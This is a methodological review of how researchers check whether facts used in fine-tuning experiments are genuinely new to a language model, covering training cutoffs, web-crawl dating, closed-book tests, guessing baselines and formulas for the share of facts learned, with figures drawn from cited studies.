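Because the facts were new, fine-tuning must have produced the perfect scores on the original news questions. The other rows show that the learning was narrow. One question asked for the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024, and GPT-4o learned the answer, 103 degrees. It gave the same answer when the date in the question was changed to a year later, but answered 93 degrees when the question was slightly reworded. The two Gemini models learned almost nothing, answering at most 6% of even the original news questions correctly.

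These scores are probably a little too high, because Wu and colleagues report each model's best result across the training lengths they tried. With 50 news questions, each answer changes the score by two points. But the study would have been much harder to interpret with older news, because a correct answer to a reworded question might have come from pre-training.

A weak point in this design is that a language model checks whether each fact is new. Pęzik and colleagues also had a language model write questions from recent articles, but they read all 8,415 candidates themselves and kept 1,713. One rejected question, from an article of April 2022, asked which horse had won the Grand National in 2021. Another asked when the Jewish New Year began in 2022, a date that calendars give years in advance.

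### New pages with old text

A web page's date is even less reliable than a news article's. *ORQA* could date only 219 of its 480 items, and for 133 of those it had to assume a date for the whole website. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages published before October 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, whose Nobel Peace Prize was announced that month, and found one dated 14 January that mentioned the prize. That error would be harmless here because it makes new text look old. The danger is that a site may republish an old text under a new date.

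A web crawl made after a model's training cutoff can still contain older text, because the crawl's date shows when a program fetched a page, not when someone wrote it. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the pre-training of six models from the OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families, using only crawls made after each model's cutoff. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been crawled before, and some of those pages had not changed since.

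The effect is visible in their results. They tested the models on questions made from daily news, using a score from 0 to 1. Further training raised the average score by 0.043 on events after the cutoff, but also by 0.027 on events before it. Öncel and colleagues attribute the second gain mainly to older content in the new crawls. A simple subtraction gives a better idea of what the models learned from new material:

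gain specific to new material = gain on post-cutoff items − gain on pre-cutoff items

The difference here is 0.043 − 0.027 = 0.016. Retraining two of the models shifted their post-cutoff scores by 0.012 and 0.015, so the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, although averaging six models should reduce that variation.

Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement too. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions rose by 16.7 points for events before the cutoff and by 12.2 points for later ones. The models also improved by an average of 0.028 on questions from articles published after the last crawl in their training data. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains do not come from memorized articles. It also suggests that a good part of the post-cutoff gain did not come from knowledge of the new events.

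### Searching for earlier copies

When the training corpus is public, a researcher can check directly whether supposedly new text appears in it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, wanted to measure how many repetitions the Pythia models needed to memorize a passage inserted into further training. The passages had to be ones the models had never seen, so the researchers chose 100 documents published after the end of 2020, the cutoff of the Pile, on which Pythia was trained. The documents came from Wikipedia, BBC News, GitHub, scientific papers and novels. The GitHub code was in Mojo, Gleam and Carbon, programming languages released after 2020.

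Besides using the dates, they looked up every document in Marone and Van Durme's Bloom filter of the Pile, then used infini-gram to rule out false alarms. No document shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile.

Huang and colleagues only had to check the wording because they were studying word-for-word memorization. A researcher who wants to teach a model new facts also has to search for the names and answers involved.

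Searching an open corpus can help even if the model's own corpus is closed. If a passage turns up in an open corpus collected before the cutoff, the passage was already on the web and the developer could have collected it too. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the developer may have crawled pages that the open corpus lacks.

### A procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B on questions about recent news.

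1. **Take the latest date for any stage of training.** This includes mid-training and any fine-tuning that produced the chosen version. Li and colleagues found no published cutoff for this model, so the researcher should use its release date, 14 August 2026. The measured boundary of March 2026 is too early to be safe.
2. **Leave a margin if the starting point is a stated cutoff.** Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months. Three would have been too few for Claude Haiku 4.5, counting from its reliable-knowledge date, and slightly too few for GPT-6 Astra. For a model with public weights, starting after the release date avoids the problem.
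3. **Search for earlier copies.** The researcher should look for both the wording and the facts in older corpora and news archives, then read the remaining questions to remove any whose answers were known or predictable before August.
4. **Include matched items from before the cutoff.** If the new questions cover September to November 2026, the older ones could cover the same months of 2024, so that both sets fall in the same sports seasons. They should come from the same news source and follow the same rules, because detectors have mistaken differences in date for signs of exposure. Comparing the gains on the two sets helps to separate new knowledge from practice with the format.
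5. **Make a new set for each new model.** The *FineTuneBench* news questions were new to GPT-4o in 2024. But Wu and colleagues published them, and the training data of Claude Haiku 4.5 run to July 2025, so that model may have seen both the articles and the questions. Li and colleagues deal with this by adding 200 questions every month.

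## How do you check that the facts are new to the model?

The most direct check is to ask the model about the facts before fine-tuning, without giving it any documents. Wrong answers are good evidence that the facts are new only if the model can answer similar questions about facts it has already learned. Even then, the model may have learned a fact but fail to produce it when asked. This check is still needed for recent sources, because a new document can contain old facts.

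### New documents and new facts

A new fact may still be easy to guess. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) introduces Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama 3 8B. One question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the answer is Miley Cyrus, for "Flowers". The ranking was new, but the song had been a hit since January 2023, so a model could guess the answer from text from before the cutoff.

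An old fact can also be new to a model. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach recent facts to a compressed version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, the model missed all 35 questions about recent launches by the company Rocket Lab. But it also missed all 14 about earlier launches, dating back to 2018, and all five about winners of the Abel Prize, a mathematics award, since 2016.

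Liu and colleagues called the recent items post-cutoff facts in an earlier version of their paper. They dropped that description because the facts the model knew differed from those it didn't in fame, not date. With only fourteen questions, the model could know up to about 19% of such launches and still miss all of them. Even so, its failure on the 35 later launches is not evidence about its cutoff. For a fine-tuning experiment, whether the model lacks the facts matters more than why it lacks them.

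Comparisons between older and newer facts therefore need similarly well-known items. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests how models use search results, and some of its facts are about athletes' clubs. Its control players had been at the same club since March 2024 or earlier, and matched the other players in league level, time at the club and prominence. It also sorts the new facts by how predictable each change was. Without search, the models judged claims about changes after their cutoffs correctly 46% to 58% of the time, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

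### Testing without documents

A closed-book test asks the model a question without giving it documents or search results. One attempt per fact is not enough, because a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another, or give the right answer only occasionally. If it answers correctly in 1% of attempts, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of including at least one correct answer, and 160 attempts have about an 80% chance.

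The result also has to be compared with a guessing rate, which Liu and colleagues estimated for each subject by assuming that the model picks at random from the answers in the set. The table shows the five largest subjects.

| Subject | Questions | Guessing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug approvals | 324 | 0.3% | 0% | 94.1% |
| Lottery draws | 99 | 1.0% | 0% | 100% |
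| Rocket launches | 35 | 5.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Formula One races | 28 | 20.0% | 21.4% | 100% |
| Mathematics prizes | 11 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 72.7% |

The 28 races had only five different winners, so the model's six correct answers are about what guessing would yield. A model that always named the most successful driver could score above 20% without knowing any result. Another way to estimate the score from guessing is to shuffle the answer key, so that each question has another question's answer, and count how many of the model's answers still match.

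The test also needs a positive control, a set of similar questions that the model should answer correctly. Without it, a score of zero could mean that the prompt doesn't work. As a control for the drug questions, Liu and colleagues asked about household drugs such as Tylenol and Ozempic, and the model got 53% right. The earlier rocket launches could not be used as a control, because the model missed those too. A more famous mission would be a better control.

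Refusals can also look like ignorance. Raghavendra and colleagues decided not to teach the new events to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 because its developers had trained it so strongly to decline questions about events after its cutoff. Scoring programs can also mark correct answers wrong. Liu and colleagues at first measured 0 of 99 correct on the lottery draws, even after training, because they had limited answers to 16 tokens. The limit cut the last digit off a correct answer, turning "Powerball 11" into "Powerball 1". They had been ready to report that arbitrary facts are harder to learn. Reading a sample of the wrong answers is an easy way to catch such errors.

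In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six base models on 1,000 randomly chosen questions about facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models scored between 3.8% and 4.9% on the biomedical facts and between 5.0% and 6.0% on the academic ones. Dai and colleagues concluded that the facts were new to the models. For part of their study, they also removed any question that a base model could already answer.

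The low scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. One biomedical question is which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo, and the expected answer is IGFBP3. Thousands of genes are active in an embryo, so a model that has learned this fact would probably name a different one and be marked wrong. Another question is which protein carries the drug acitretin. The answer is albumin, which carries so many drugs that a guess has a good chance of being right.

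### Facts that the model has stored but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether models fail to answer factual questions because they lack the fact or because they cannot retrieve it. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The 2,150 facts in the test came from Wikipedia, which most models have probably read.

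For each question, they collected eight answers and calculated

g = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

They test whether a fact is encoded, or stored, with two prompts that contain the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would appear. One prompt asks the model to continue the text and the other ends with a question. They count the fact as encoded if *g* exceeds 0.5 on at least one of these prompts. They count it as known only if *g* exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two in each direction.

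By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. An ordinary closed-book test could therefore wrongly classify many facts as new. Smaller models, which most fine-tuning experiments use, store fewer facts, so more of their wrong answers probably involve facts they never stored.

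A check for new facts should use the more lenient of the two rules and assume that a fact was in the pre-training data if any wording, direction or passage of surrounding text reliably brings out the answer. Surrounding text can also make an answer easier to guess, so this test too needs comparison items from after the model's release.

Researchers often test every question once and keep only those the model gets wrong, but this understates what the model already knows. Suppose a model has never seen 800 of 1,000 facts and can recall each of the other 200 half the time. It will miss all 800 and about 100 of the 200, so the filtered set has 900 questions. On a second test, it will answer about 50 of these correctly, or 5.6%, without any further training. The starting score should therefore come from a new test run after the filtering.

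*LUMOS* (2026), which compares models on facts they have and have not seen, ran its analysis on two sets: one filtered to keep only questions that models had failed to answer, and one chosen only by date. The date-only set avoids the filter's selection bias but may contain questions that a model can answer from older knowledge. Several of the main patterns appeared in both sets, but the size of the differences changed. Reporting both sets lets readers see how much the filter affects the results.

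### Practice that raises the score without new facts

Facts100 shows why the starting score needs a second measurement. Each event has a direct question and one that requires another step, such as who the father of that most-streamed artist is. Raghavendra and colleagues tested the Llama 3 8B base model and a version they had trained on 2,700 older questions that require recalling an event and then reasoning from it. The training questions contained no facts from after the cutoff.

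| Model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 12% |
| After reasoning practice | 32% | 27% |
| Base model, taught the events | 65% | 37% |
| After practice, taught the events | 81% | 55% |

Practice alone quadrupled the score on direct questions. Raghavendra and colleagues still describe both starting scores as poor and attribute them to missing knowledge. With 100 questions, however, a rise of 24 points is too large to be noise. The model may have become better at answering in the expected form, guessing, or recalling facts it had learned before March 2023. Some of its training data may also have been newer than the cutoff.

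The base model's 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how much it knew. In another experiment, they trained both models on plain statements of the events instead of questions with answers. Afterwards, the base model scored 35% on direct questions, a gain of 27 points, and the practised model scored 34%, a gain of only 2. The base model's gain suggests that the method taught many facts, while the practised model's suggests that it taught almost none. Since the result depends so much on the starting point, each model needs its own starting score, preferably measured both before and after practice that teaches no new facts.

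### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Sorting facts only into known and unknown hides a lot of variation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts into four categories with a method they call SliCK. They put each question to a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

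| Category | The model's answers | Example | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
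| Unknown | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

With so many attempts, the test is unlikely to miss a fact the model can recall, but the model is also more likely to guess correctly by luck. Its answers about Scott McGrew included film director, actor and musician as well as journalist, so it may have been guessing common occupations. This does little harm when choosing new facts, because it only causes some facts that are new to be discarded.

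To check the Unknown category, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other facts and tested it again on the Unknown questions. It answered at most 3.2% of them correctly, so they conclude that at most about 3% of the category was misclassified. The check cannot detect a known fact that remains hard to recall after fine-tuning, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that such facts may be common.

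Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong that it could previously answer. After 50 passes through a dataset of only Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped at the best point. They summarize the effect with a fitted equation:

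test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If the model learns a dataset completely, the equation predicts 28.6% when all the facts are Unknown and 36.4% when half are. Two datasets of equal quality could therefore differ by almost 8 points just because the model already knew half of one. The experiment used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

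Kaplan and colleagues used three sets of facts, a design that would suit many fine-tuning experiments. Training on known facts shows whether the model has learned the task format, and training on unknown facts shows whether it can learn new ones. Known facts left out of training show how much the model forgets.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Known facts | Unknown facts | Known facts left out of training |
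|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Only the attention layers change | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Fine-tuning on known facts only | 99.9% | – | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model mastered the format but learned almost none of the new facts. A single score combining known and unknown facts would have made it appear to have learned nearly half of its training material.

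Ordinary instruction datasets are harder to sort because one answer may contain a dozen facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the answers in a crowd-written instruction dataset into separate claims and write five questions about each. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of its questions produced an answer that supported it and at most two produced one that contradicted it. By this rule, the model already knew 79.4% of the factual claims, so a dataset that wasn't designed to teach facts may still contain many that are new to the model.

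Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the training answers, keeping the prompts and the number of examples fixed. They asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of the factual claims in training | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
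| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The result supports Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unknown facts makes a model less accurate. But the model trained only on known claims also declined to write 214 of the biographies, so part of its better accuracy comes from avoiding people it knew little about. A half-unknown dataset reduced accuracy about as much as an entirely unknown one. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and the training answers were somewhat shorter at 0%. Still, the result is a good reason to report the known share of a dataset along with any result about factual accuracy.

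### Invented facts

A researcher can also invent facts instead of checking whether the model knows real ones, as *FineTuneBench* does with its made-up people. These people's occupations may still be easy to guess, so the closed-book test remains useful.

Programs usually write invented facts from a few templates, so the sentences tend to be very regular. Liu and colleagues first used synthetic biographies, and two of their three kinds of question almost repeated the start of a training sentence. With 10,000 invented facts, the small Qwen model recalled 65.9% of the cities, which it could give by continuing a sentence nearly word for word, but only 17.7% of the employers. A high score on such a question may show little more than that the model can finish a familiar sentence. When they later used real facts, they searched for training sentences that began with a test question and found 52 that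 needed correcting.

Gekhman and colleagues decided against invented facts for a different reason. If both the person and the birthplace are fictional, the experiment leaves out the usual case, in which a model has learned about a person but lacks a detail. If the person is real and only the detail is false, the experiment changes existing knowledge. Teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, contradicts a fact it has probably learned.

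The form of an invented name can reverse a conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented places with either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random codes, such as Loc_fcfb42. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew quickly with the number of new places. Random codes caused almost no damage, even after a million facts, so a researcher who used only the codes would conclude that teaching new facts is safe.

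Lottery results have some advantages of both kinds. They are real, but nobody can infer one from general knowledge, because each Powerball draw has 292,201,338 equally likely outcomes. The 1% guessing rate in Liu and colleagues' table is far too high here, because it applies only if the model has a list of the 99 answers. But most facts worth teaching are connected to other facts, and testing a model on random numbers cannot show whether it has understood those connections.

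The best design probably uses real facts for the main result and invented ones as a check. If a method teaches both about equally well, earlier exposure to the real facts is unlikely to explain its success.

### From two scores to the share of facts learned

Suppose the model answers a share *k* of the questions from knowledge and guesses the rest with a success rate *g*. Its score is then

score = k + (1 − k) × g

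If the guessing rate stays the same and the model forgets nothing, *g* cancels out, and the share of previously unknown facts that it learned is

share learned = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

For the Llama 3 base model in Facts100, the score on direct questions rose from 8% to 65% after fine-tuning on the events. The gain is 57 points, so the formula puts the share learned at 57 ÷ 92 = 62%. But reasoning practice without the new facts raised the same base model's score to 32%. Starting from that score, the gain is 33 points, and the share learned is 33 ÷ 68 = 49%.

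The true figure probably lies between the two, because teaching the events also gave the model practice in the answer format, but with far fewer examples than the separate practice. The calculation is simpler for the model that had already practised, because its own starting score of 32% serves as the baseline. It rose to 81%, so it learned 49 ÷ 68 = 72% of the facts it had lacked. Its raw gain of 49 points was smaller than the base model's 57, although it learned a larger share of the facts it had lacked.

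The formula underestimates the share learned if the model forgets answers it got right at the start. If the practised model had forgotten five of those 32 answers, 27 of its 81 correct answers would be old and 54 new, and the share learned would be 54 ÷ 68 = 79%. Researchers can avoid this error by saving the result for every question and counting how many wrong answers became right.

Liu and colleagues did this for 2,000 obscure facts from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Their small model's score rose from 15.7% to 81.8%. The formula gives a share of 78.4% (66.1 ÷ 84.3), close to the direct count of 78.5%, so the model forgot almost none of the facts it already knew.

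The share also depends on what counts as learning. The practised model had trained on the direct questions, so its 72% measures recall of trained answers. On the two-step questions, its score rose from 27% to 55%, a share of 38%. Dai and colleagues found a wider gap. Their models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the facts when asked the training questions, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required combining two facts.
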